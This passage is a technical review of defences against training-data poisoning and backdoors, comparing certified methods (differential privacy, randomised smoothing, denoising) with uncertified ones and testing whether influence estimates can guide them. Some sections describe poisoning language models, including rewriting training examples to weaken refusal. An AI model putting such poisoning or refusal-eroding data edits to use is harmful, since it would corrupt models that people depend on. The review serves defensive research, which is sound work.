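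FRIENDS nevertheless did far better than no defence when Van and colleagues poisoned every image. But only a quarter of those images had class-wise patterns, and the random component may account for much of the improvement. Testing each component on class-wise patterns alone would show how much each helps against them. Liu and colleagues designed FRIENDS for targeted and backdoor attacks and tested it only on those.

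## The case for noise that comes with a guarantee

The success rates of HINT, FRIENDS and adversarial training come mostly from tests against attacks that predate the defence. An attacker who knows the defence may do much better. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) tested a defence that averages four training images at a time. Gradient matching succeeded in 5% of 20 trials when the attacker was unaware of the averaging, and in 55% when the attacker accounted for it.

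One response is to add noise only where it supports a proof, as certified defences do and HINT does not. The proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, but in practice it requires random noise with a known distribution.

### Limiting what one example can do

Differentially private training, or DP-SGD, adds noise to the gradients instead of the images. At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit $C$. It then adds the gradients together, adds Gaussian noise and updates the model. For a batch of $B$ examples and noise level $s$, it follows the gradient

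$$g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla\ell_i\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\nabla\ell_i\|_2}\right) + s\,C\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

Clipping limits how far one poison can move the parameters in a single step, and the noise hides movements of that size. The resulting guarantee compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one example. Training is differentially private if, for every set $U$ of possible models,

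$$P[\text{model from } D' \in U] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\text{model from } D \in U] + \kappa$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ are, the stronger the privacy. (Most papers write $\kappa$ as $\delta$, the symbol used above for changes to an image.) To apply this to poisoning, let $U$ be the set of models that give the target image the attacker's class. If that happens with probability $p_0$ on clean data, one poison can raise the probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}p_0 + \kappa$. Applying the inequality once for each of $l$ poisons gives the group-privacy bound:

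$$p_l \le e^{l\varepsilon}p_0 + \kappa\,\frac{e^{l\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

The bound loosens quickly as the number of poisons grows. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) tested private training with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of giving the target the attacker's class by accident. Under the bound, one poison could raise this to as much as 7.7%, two to 26% and three to 76%. With four, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. The paper's attacks used 500 poisons, and keeping the bound below 50% for that many would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.008 or less, even with $\kappa = 0$.

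Private training nevertheless worked well in the experiment. Over 100 trials it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 65% to 4%, though test accuracy fell from 92.3% to 76.0%. In transfer learning it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 7% with no loss of accuracy. The proof can't explain these results, because it stops giving a useful bound long before 500 poisons. The results are evidence that clipping and noise disrupt known attacks, which is the same kind of evidence that supports FRIENDS.

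Borgnia and colleagues had found the opposite, with gradient matching succeeding 86.25% of the time against DP-SGD. But their network used batch normalisation, which rescales each image's values using the rest of its batch, so there was no separate gradient to clip for each example. They instead clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole, which does not limit any single example's share of the update. Their result is therefore weak evidence about private training done properly.

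### Mixing images before adding noise

DP-InstaHide adds its noise to the images. The program picks $k$ training images at random, averages their pixels and their labels, and adds Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Each image makes up only $1/k$ of the mixture, so it takes less noise to hide it. For $T$ mixtures made from $n$ images with noise of scale $b$, Borgnia and colleagues prove privacy with $\kappa = 0$ and, at the settings considered here,

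$$\varepsilon = T\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\left(e^{1/(kb)} - 1\right)\right) \le \frac{T}{kb}$$

They describe this as making the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than noise alone would. The formula gives a much larger improvement at realistic settings, but the guarantee is still worthless. With $n = T = 50{,}000$, as in their own calculations for CIFAR-10, and a noise scale of 16 out of 255, $\varepsilon$ is about 256,000 without mixing and about 210 with four-way mixing. An $\varepsilon$ of 210 allows one poison to multiply the attacker's chances by up to $e^{210}$. The theorem also assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1, but for colour photographs the total can be many times larger.

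As with private training, the better argument for the method comes from experiments. MaxUp was the strongest mixing-style defence against an attacker who knew about it. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The attacker still succeeded in 20% of trials, but adding Laplace noise with a scale of 16 stopped the attack completely. This is a harder test than one with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but the privacy theorem covers only ordinary mixing, not MaxUp.

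### Voting among models trained on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing takes its guarantee from a vote among many models. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes a version for attacks on labels, in which each model trains on randomly flipped labels and a larger winning margin gives protection against more tampering. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply the idea to pixels, with backdoor attacks in mind:

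1. Make $N$ copies of the training set, adding new Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every image in each copy.
2. Train one model on each copy.
3. Let the models vote on the test image. From the counts, work out a lower limit $p_A$ on the winning class's true share and an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's.
4. Calculate the amount of poisoning that could not have changed the winner.

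Let $\|\delta\|_2$ be the overall length of the attacker's changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths over all the training images. The winner is safe as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{z_A - z_B}{2}\,\sigma$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ converted into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

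The proof treats the vote as a statistical test. Each model is trained on a noisy copy of the training set, and its prediction can be used to guess whether that copy came from the clean set or the poisoned one. If the attacker's total change is small compared with $\sigma$, the distributions of noisy copies from the two sets overlap so much that even the best possible test will often guess wrong. The predictions therefore can't differ much between the two sets, whatever the training method or the attack.

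With $\sigma = 0.2$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is $0.2 \times 1.28$, or 0.256. The radius limits the total change to the training set, so an attacker who poisons 500 images equally can change each by only $0.256/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.011. The attacks used in tests are far larger. Hong and colleagues calculate that changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 16 out of 255 gives a change of length 3.48. For 500 images, the total can reach 78, about 300 times the radius. More agreement among the models would not help much. Even if 1,000 models voted unanimously, we could only conclude with 99.9% confidence that the true share is above 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.49 at this noise level.

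Weber and colleagues tested much smaller changes. They fine-tuned 1,000 pretrained networks on noisy copies of 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, with a one-pixel backdoor pattern of length 0.1. They counted only triggered test images that had fooled an ordinarily trained model, so that model scored zero. The networks' combined vote was correct on 42.9% of these images. The certified accuracy was 24.5%, the share on which the vote was correct and the pattern in the training data provably could not have changed it. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 56.7%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training.

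Networks trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so test images need noise too, but drawing it independently for each image would weaken the bound. Weber and colleagues therefore used each trained model's file to generate a fixed noise pattern and made it part of that model. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

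The certificate covers changes to pixels but not to labels. It compares the poisoned training set with one that has clean pixels and the same labels, including any that the attacker altered. This gap doesn't matter for clean-label poisons, whose labels are correct, but many backdoor attacks also change labels.

### Keeping most poisons out of each model

Every model in RAB trains on every poison, so the radius for each poisoned image shrinks as more images are poisoned. An older certified method, bagging, trains each model on a small random sample of the data, so many models see no poisons. But its certificate is calculated as if a single poison were enough to ruin a model, however small the change. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines the two methods. Its attacker can change up to $m$ training images, each by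 a limited amount, and can also change labels and the test image within limits.

The statistical test behind RAB's proof becomes intractable here, since there are $n^k$ ways to draw $k$ images from $n$ with replacement. Rose and Oprea instead put a limit on how far apart the clean and poisoned piles of noisy samples can be. They measure this with f-divergences. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, and a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$,

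$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]$$

The ratio in brackets compares how likely a sample is under each distribution. If the distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The simplest example is total variation distance, where $f(t) = |t-1|/2$. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most $\tau$, poisoning can change each class's share of the vote by at most $\tau$, so it cannot change which class wins when the lead is more than $2\tau$.

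To bound $\tau$, they group the samples by the number of poisons in them, $s$. For Gaussian noise and changes of length at most $c$ to each poisoned image,

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

where $P(s)$ is the chance of drawing $s$ poisons and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. Take samples of 100 images from a training set of 50,000 in which 500 are poisons, with $c = \sigma$. About 37% of samples contain no poison and add nothing to the sum. Another 37% contain exactly one, for which the term in brackets is only 0.38. The total is 0.29, so a vote of 80% to 20% is safe. Plain bagging would count every sample with a poison in it as lost, giving $\tau = 0.63$, and no lead could be large enough. It would need smaller samples, from which the models would learn less. With RAB all 500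 poisons are in every copy, and $\tau$ is almost exactly 1.

The full framework replaces total variation with other f-divergences that give tighter bounds. It also has rules for combining noise on pixels, labels and the test image, so a new combination doesn't need a new proof. It exactly reproduces the certificates of plain bagging and of BagFlip, an earlier method that combines bagging with randomly flipped pixel values and labels.

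Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. In one test, the models had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and a backdoor attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a length of 1. RAB certified nothing useful once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, while the new method still had a certified accuracy above 45% at 2%. On the same two digits, adding label noise extended the certificate to 3.5% against an attacker who could also change labels. With all ten digits or all ten CIFAR-10 classes, label noise did more harm than good.

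The improvement over plain bagging shrinks quickly as the attacker's changes grow. On MNIST, the new certificate was much better for changes of length 1 but hardly better for changes of length 2. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a digit alters each pixel by 0.036. Van and colleagues let their untargeted attacker change each MNIST pixel by 0.3, which allows a length of 8.4, and poisoned at least 20% of the images.

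### Adding noise and then removing it

Smoothing lowers accuracy partly because the models learn from noisy images. Hong and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to each training image, which should mask the attacker's changes. A publicly available diffusion model then removes the noise in a single step, restoring something like the original image. Training is otherwise unchanged, and the smoothing proof still applies because anything done to the images after the noise is added counts as part of the training procedure.

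To calculate certificates, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models, each on its own noised and denoised copy of the training data. At 15 seconds per model, this took only 1.7 days on one graphics processor. The models' accuracy on clean data fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. For practical use, they recommend denoising the data once and training a single model. They compared this version with other defences, including ROE (run-off election), a certified method that trains 250 models on separate parts of the data. The table gives attack success rates over 100 trials, with test accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. The noise added before denoising had $\sigma = 0.1$.

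| Defence | Gradient matching | Sleeper Agent | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 (92.3) | 35 (92.4) | 100 (93.5) |
| Denoising | 9 (86.5) | 17 (86.0) | 0 (93.5) |
| FRIENDS | 8 (87.6) | 14 (87.4) | 10 (90.2) |
| Private training | 4 (76.0) | 5 (74.8) | 7 (93.9) |
| Adversarial training | 2 (66.5) | 6 (69.0) | 96 (90.3) |
| ROE | 10 (70.2) | 12 (68.6) | not tested |

Hong and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that denoising reduces attack success the most and keeps the most accuracy. Denoising had the lowest attack success against Bullseye Polytope, and the difference from FRIENDS is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.002), but private training kept slightly more accuracy. When the victim trained from scratch, FRIENDS had slightly lower attack success and slightly higher accuracy than denoising. The comparison did not include EPIC,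 but it gives a better estimate for FRIENDS than the earlier experiments with 5 or 20 trials. With FRIENDS, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 10% of the time, much closer to the 8% in *PUREVQ-GAN* than to the 35% that Liu and colleagues reported.

Denoising did much worse when the attacker's limit applied to the overall length of each change instead of to every pixel. At $\sigma = 0.1$, gradient matching still succeeded in 54% of trials, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. Increasing the noise to $\sigma = 0.25$ cut gradient matching's success rate to 10%, but left the model with 72.3% accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time at $\sigma = 0.1$, even with the usual limit on each pixel.

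Some of the lost accuracy is recoverable. Against gradient matching at $\sigma = 0.25$, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k raised accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0%, and the attack never succeeded. Hong and colleagues also tried training on the raw, possibly poisoned data for ten epochs before switching to the denoised data. They argue that the certificate still holds with both changes because neither alters the training algorithm. This seems right for pretraining on clean outside data but wrong for the second method, since any poisons influence the model during the first ten epochs without noise having been added to them.

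Pooladzandi, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, clean the data with generative models but do not claim a certificate. They use a diffusion model, an energy-based model or both. An energy-based model scores how natural each image looks, and the program repeatedly changes the image slightly to improve its score, adding a little random noise each time. In slides on the same work, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that the method keeps its performance even when the generative model's training data contain poisons or come from a quite different source. If so, the defender would not need a trusted dataset to train the generative model.

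*PUREVQ-GAN* reports that its method, which needs only one pass per image, is 50 times faster than diffusion methods. Unlike most of these uncertified methods, *ECLIPSE*, the diffusion defence against untargeted poisons, was also tested against an adaptive attack built by its own designers. They report that the defence held up, but an attack by people with no stake in it would be a better test.

### The reply from uncertified defences

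A supporter of FRIENDS or HINT can point out that the certified version of these methods is often a different model from the practical one. The single denoised model in the table has no certificate, because the proof applies to the vote of many models. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to train hundreds or thousands of models, keep them all and run them on every new image. The largest certificates also need enough noise to reduce accuracy considerably, and they still cover only much smaller attacks than those in the table. For untargeted attacks that poison most of the training set, none of these methods gives a useful guarantee.

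Hong and colleagues found that poisoning attacks fail even at sizes where their proofs guarantee nothing, whereas attacks on finished models come within a few percentage points of what the proofs allow. They suggest that either the proofs are too pessimistic or today's attacks are too weak. If the proofs are too pessimistic, requiring a proof means rejecting defences that work. If the attacks are too weak, that partly explains their low success rates against FRIENDS and HINT, which may rise as attacks improve.

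The experiment with four-way mixing gives some support to the second explanation, since the attack did far better once the attacker planned for the defence. Hong and colleagues leave designing an adaptive attack on FRIENDS to future work. Until someone builds a strong one, the results for FRIENDS mainly show how it performs against attackers who haven't planned for it. For now, certificates are most useful where the attacker can tamper with only a few examples and the task is easy enough for models to learn from small or noisy samples.

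## Are influence estimates accurate enough in deep networks?

HINT's noise lowers the validation loss only if the influence formula predicts the effect of changing an image reasonably well. The formula assumes a convex loss and a fully trained model, but HINT first applies it to ResNet-18 after at most four epochs and through the top layers only, so neither assumption holds. Other tests suggest that influence functions often give poor predictions of the results of retraining deep networks. But HINT may not need good predictions, because noise that points only roughly in the right direction still helps.

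### What the estimates measure

The best-known case against the estimates is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021). According to Van and colleagues' summary, the estimated change in loss may not match the real one in a deep network, the mismatch grows with the network's depth and width, and accuracy also depends on how the network was trained. Goldblum and colleagues go further in their survey, concluding that influence functions work for classical algorithms but do not effectively capture how modern deep networks depend on their data.

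Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) asked what the estimates measure, if they don't measure the effect of retraining. Their paper, *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, proposes a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the current parameters $\hat\theta$, whether or not training has finished, and solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_2^2$$

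The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs on the training images. (For an ordinary classifier, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities.) The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. Without the middle term, the minimum is $\hat\theta$ itself, so the derivation no longer needs training to have converged. For a small $\epsilon$, the solution moves by about

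$$-\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

where $G$, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the curvature of the first term. It never curves downwards, so the inverse always exists. Rosser and colleagues use this version of the formula in their influence-guided attack, because they consider the original often inaccurate for modern networks.

On this reading, an influence score estimates the effect of a little further training on one example if the model's other outputs were held nearly fixed. This estimate suits HINT better than it suits predicting the effect of retraining from scratch, because HINT changes the images and then continues training the same model. But on CIFAR-10, HINT trains for 10, 25 and 40 epochs after its three noise updates, without constraining the other outputs. A defender whose model has already learned the poison also wants some of those outputs to change.

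### Estimates made early in training

The three-point example shows what can go wrong when influence is estimated too early. Suppose the slope $\theta$ starts at 0, reaches 0.6 by the end of the warm-up, and would reach $7/6$ with full training. The table compares the influences at the end of the warm-up and at the end of full training.

| Training point | Upweighting score at 0.6 | Upweighting score at 7/6 | Perturbation influence at 0.6 | Perturbation influence at 7/6 |
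|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), clean | −0.08 | −0.014 | +0.04 | −0.111 |
| (2,2), clean | −0.32 | −0.056 | +0.08 | −0.222 |
| (1,2), poison | −0.28 | +0.069 | −0.16 | −0.028 |

At 0.6, every point looks helpful, including the poison, because the slope is still too low and every point pulls it up. A defender who changes only the top-ranked point would choose the clean point $(2,2)$ and lower its $x$. This is the wrong direction, because lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.9 raises the validation loss at the end of training from 0.0139 to 0.0225.

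A network trained for four epochs on CIFAR-10 has usually learned much more than this model has at 0.6, so the example exaggerates the problem. HINT's later noise updates could also correct an early mistake in the direction of the noise, though not in the choice of images.

### Ranking images and changing pixels

Van and colleagues respond to the fragility objection by arguing that the estimated changes in loss, though inaccurate, are still highly correlated with the real ones. They add that HINT depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their values, because it selects the top share of images.

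For the correlation, they cite Koh and Liang's 2017 paper, which came out before Basu and colleagues' tests. Koh and Liang did compare estimates with retraining for a network with no frozen layers, but it was a small one trained on handwritten digits, so we can't infer much from the result about a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The second step covers only the selection of images. The noise depends on the sign and size of every pixel's influence, and the estimates of either could be wrong even if the images are ranked correctly.

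A better reply is that the noise can be useful without being accurate. Let $\mathcal{I}_i$ be the true per-pixel influence of image $i$ and $\hat{\mathcal{I}}_i$ HINT's estimate. For a small step, the validation loss changes by about

$$-\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i\in D_s}\hat{\mathcal{I}}_i\cdot\mathcal{I}_i$$

This is an improvement whenever the estimated and true directions are, on the whole, less than 90 degrees apart. If the estimate has the right length but the cosine of the angle is only 0.2, the defender gets a fifth of the predicted improvement. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a cosine of about 0.018, positive or negative, so even this poor estimate would do about eleven times better than typical random noise. HINT therefore needs the cosine to be clearly above zero in a real network. A defender could check this by making a small change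 to some images, training for another epoch, and comparing the change in validation loss with the prediction.

### Finding poisons by their influence

Researchers who use influence to find poisons have tested rankings more directly. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) considered a defender who has noticed one misclassified test image after an attack and wants to find the training images responsible. They scored every training image by its influence on that prediction. Their standard method was EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer and is common for large models.

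They found that the raw scores often failed to pick out the poisons, so they measured how the scores changed when they altered the test image $z_t$:

$$\Delta_j(z_i) = \mathcal{I}\big(z_i, g_j(z_t)\big) - \mathcal{I}(z_i, z_t)$$

Each transformation $g_j$ gives the test image a random label and also blurs, rotates or recolours it. A poison supports one wrong answer for one image, so its score should drop sharply under every transformation, while a clean image's score should show no consistent trend. (In the paper's results, a high score means support for the wrong prediction, although the printed formula has the opposite sign.) The method flags a training image if its score drops below a threshold under nearly all the transformations. The defender then removes the flagged images and retrains.

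Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two datasets, with three attacks on each. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three random seeds. For each attack, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisons. Recall is the share of poisons flagged, and precision is the share of flagged images that were poisons. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen poison ranks above a randomly chosen clean image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

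| Attack | Method | Recall | Precision | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger | EK-FAC | 100% | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Frequency trigger | Δ-Influence | 100% | 13.3% | 0.96 |
| BadNet patch | EK-FAC | 67.1% | 2.8% | 0.87 |
| BadNet patch | Δ-Influence | 99.1% | 17.6% | 0.95 |
| Gradient matching | EK-FAC | 17.4% | 0.8% | 0.57 |
| Gradient matching | Δ-Influence | 19.4% | 3.3% | 0.38 |

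The standard scores ranked poisons fairly well for the two backdoor attacks, which also change the labels. They did badly on gradient matching, the only one of the three attacks that Van and colleagues used to test HINT. EK-FAC flagged about 11,000 images and caught 87 poisons, fewer than the roughly 110 that removing as many images at random would have caught. TRAK, another estimator, had a ranking score of 0.50.

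These figures understate the accuracy of influence estimates, because most gradient-matching poisons do nothing and an accurate method should give those a low score. The attack stopped working after Li and colleagues removed the images that Δ-Influence had flagged, including about 97 poisons, but succeeded every time when they instead removed the other 403 poisons. Δ-Influence had therefore found the images the attack depended on, despite a ranking score below 0.5. Yang and colleagues likewise found that a small share of such poisons can be enough for an attack.

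Removing the flagged images and retraining is a fairer test. Δ-Influence cut the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, and EK-FAC did so in three. Influence scores from a fully trained ResNet-18 can therefore help identify poisons, but simply ranking images by score is often not enough. HINT's scores come from an earlier model and fewer layers.

HINT also lacks the misclassified test image that made this search possible. Its scores measure the effect on average validation loss, which a targeted attack hardly changes. In one test, Li and colleagues replaced the affected test image with a known poison, and the attack survived every time on CIFAR-10. So the choice of reference image can matter as much as the accuracy of the formula.

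Accuracy also depends on how influence scores from several test images are combined. On Imagenette with BadNet poisons, EK-FAC's precision was 22.1% with one affected test image and only 26.6% with ten. Flagging only the training images that scored highly for most of the ten raised it to 48.9%. HINT averages the loss over 1,000 validation images, which is closer to the approach that reached 26.6%.

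Influence ranking has done better on text. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, defend language models that someone fine-tunes to write summaries. Their attackers pair documents with bad summaries, for example a negative summary of a positive article. The defence has three steps:

1. Fine-tune on the suspect data, estimate each example's influence on the loss over 1,000 clean documents, and keep the 20% with the largest absolute scores.
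2. Check those examples for reversed sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and biased descriptions.
3. Adjust the model to raise its loss on the flagged examples, which partly undoes what it learned from them.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% of examples by absolute influence contained between 71% and 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack, compared with 20% expected by chance. This first step is close to HINT's selection rule, which also ranks examples by absolute influence on a small clean set. The result supports the ranking argument for poisons that change a model's general behaviour, which are closer to an untargeted attack than to gradient matching.

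The later figures are harder to interpret. Thota and Nilizadeh report recall of 84% to 94% after the content checks, which is higher than the share of poisons that reached those checks, so recall presumably counts only the poisons in the top 20%. When they spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. If the same counting applies, the defence missed many more poisons than 73.8% recall implies, because only about a third of them had high influence.

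An attacker might also interfere with the scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, found that small changes to a model can alter its influence scores in whatever way the attacker wants. They showed this for logistic regression on the features of a ResNet, which is the kind of model HINT assumes when it uses only the last layer. But their attack involves changing the model directly, which HINT's attacker can't do because they can change only the training data.

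### Training randomness and sharp minima

Even a perfect influence estimate for one trained model might not hold for the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one digit. One of those images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Over several runs, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which adds up gradient similarities during training) each selected noticeably different sets of images from run to run.

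Panda and colleagues therefore define influence with a statistical test, which measures how easily someone could tell many models trained with an example from many trained without it, using their performance on a test image. They argue that when training takes many small steps, the result reduces to one number $\mu$, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1. The best guess about which group a single model came from is right with probability $\Phi(|\mu|/2)$, which is 52% for $\mu = 0.1$ and 93% for $\mu = 3$. Hundreds of training runs would take too much computation, so the method estimates $\mu$ from gradients within a single run. They report much more consistent scores on MNIST, and say that the method reliably detected poisons meant to steer the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model.

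This instability is a serious problem for someone who scores the data in one run, deletes examples and trains again. It matters less for HINT, which scores the images and uses the scores within the same run, so the noise only needs to help the model already in training. The order of the images in the remaining epochs is still random, however.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, blame a different part of the calculation. Most earlier work tried to estimate the shift in the parameters more accurately. Ye and colleagues argue that even an exact shift gives the wrong answer if the validation loss curves sharply, because the formula treats that loss as a straight line. They prove a bound on how often an estimate has the wrong sign:

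$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2m^2}{R^2}\right), \qquad R = \max_{\|\Delta\|\le q} L_{\text{val}}(\theta+\Delta)$$

Here $m$ measures how far the average estimates for truly helpful and truly harmful examples lie from zero. $R$ is the highest validation loss within a distance $q$ of the current parameters, so it is large if the loss is high or rises steeply nearby. To guarantee that at most 5% of the signs are wrong, $R$ would have to be below about $0.82m$. The theorem assumes that the estimates have the right sign on average, so it mainly explains what makes them better or worse.

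Their experiment is more relevant to HINT's early start. They used influence to find wrong labels in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, and measured detection performance throughout training. Performance rose and fell with validation accuracy, and the estimates became ineffective once the model had converged on the faulty data. The original theory requires a converged model, but a model that has fully learned the poisoned data may give worse estimates than an earlier one. HINT's short warm-up might therefore help in a heavily poisoned dataset, if the model has learned enough to avoid the mistake in the three-point example.

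Moving the model to a flatter region of the validation loss did not fix the standard influence formula. As Ye and colleagues trained the model towards a flat minimum, the gradients of that loss shrank, the estimated influences of clean examples approached zero, and detection got worse. They had to use second derivatives of the validation loss to get better results. HINT uses the first derivative, so simply flattening the validation loss might leave it with little signal.

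### Direct tests of influence-guided changes

Rosser and colleagues provide the best evidence that per-pixel influence points in a useful direction. In their CIFAR-10 attack on a network with no frozen layers, random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbations had almost no effect, so the estimated direction must have been partly right.

Some of the accuracy of influence estimates may carry over to other models. Researchers trained a small ResNet and a simple convolutional network, computed changes with each, and tested each set of changes on both networks. The changes worked much better on the network that had produced them. On the other network, they often raised the probability of the target class by 0.2 to 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for random noise. But the researchers plotted the best result from three test images for each pair of classes, so a typical result would be weaker.

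The conditions were also more favourable than HINT's. Rosser and colleagues computed the changes for a model that had trained for ten epochs, used EK-FAC, targeted one image at a time, and retrained from epoch 9 for a single epoch. HINT starts earlier and uses fewer layers, and its effect must last much longer. On a simple letter-substitution cipher, they found it difficult to change the output of a language-type network that was already confident. In one case, the attacker's answer gained 2.24 in log-probability relative to the correct one, but the network still gave the correct answer a much higher probability.

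*From Reweighting to Rewriting* says that the attack works reliably only on images, and that its effects on transformers and language models fade with longer training. The paper's own experiments compare several ways of using the same influence scores. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters and ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They took 2.5% of the training examples from each end of the ranking and tried deleting them, doubling their weight, or rewriting the answers while keeping the questions. They also made the same changes to random examples, and kept the order of the training data fixed.

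Deleting and upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way, even though influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Varying the weight produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting examples had a much larger effect, and the effect was larger for influential examples than for random ones. The same contrast appeared for harmful requests. The table gives one model's score on HarmBench, where higher means safer. The model scored 0.841 when trained on the unmodified data.

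| Change | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

An example is "helpful" here if the formula predicts that giving it more weight will increase refusal. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the refusal score, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it, the opposite of what the formula predicted. But discouraging refusal in the helpful examples lowered the score nearly twice as much as doing so in random ones. The influence scores therefore identified examples that strongly affected refusal, but did not correctly predict the effect of changing their weight.

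That is mildly encouraging for HINT, which also uses upweighting scores to find images and then changes their content. But the researchers chose new answers that would obviously affect refusal. Images have no equivalent that a defender could write in, so HINT has to calculate its noise from another influence estimate.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

A defender can avoid the influence approximation by working out how every step of training depended on the pixels. Training is a sequence of updates, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient for the current batch and $\eta_t$ the step size. If the noise on an image changes slightly, the parameters after each step change in two ways. They inherit part of the change from the previous step, and they receive a new one if the image is in the batch:

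$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta} - \eta_t\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial\delta}$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian for that batch. Applying this rule through the last step and multiplying by the validation gradient gives the exact rate at which the final validation loss changes with each pixel, called a metagradient. In practice, the program works backwards from the final loss, so one backward pass computes the metagradient for every pixel of every image.

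The metagradient would reduce to the influence formula if every step used the full dataset, the same step size and the parameters from the end of training. The factors $(I-\eta H)$ would then form a geometric series that adds up to $H^{-1}/\eta$. For a real network, the metagradient uses the parameters and step sizes that actually occurred during training, in every layer. It doesn't require a convex loss or a converged model.

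*Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect language models, describes MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a method that works back through the full training process to estimate what would change if a document were missing. An attacker could benefit from the same idea. Rosser and colleagues suggest that someone who modelled the whole pipeline could compute changes to the data that survive later fine-tuning.

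For HINT, a metagradient would be the exact slope of Van and colleagues' objective, the validation loss after training on the changed images. The defender could train to the end, adjust the noise on every image, and train again, repeating this until the loss stopped falling. Each round would account for the noise already on the other images, and noise could be present from the first epoch without a warm-up.

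This procedure would take much more computation than HINT, which adds about 50% to the training time. Each round needs a full training run and a backward pass through it. ResNet-18 takes about 30,600 steps in Van and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set-up, and saving its 11 million parameters after every step would take about 1.3 terabytes. Saving fewer copies and recomputing the steps between them reduces the storage but takes more time.

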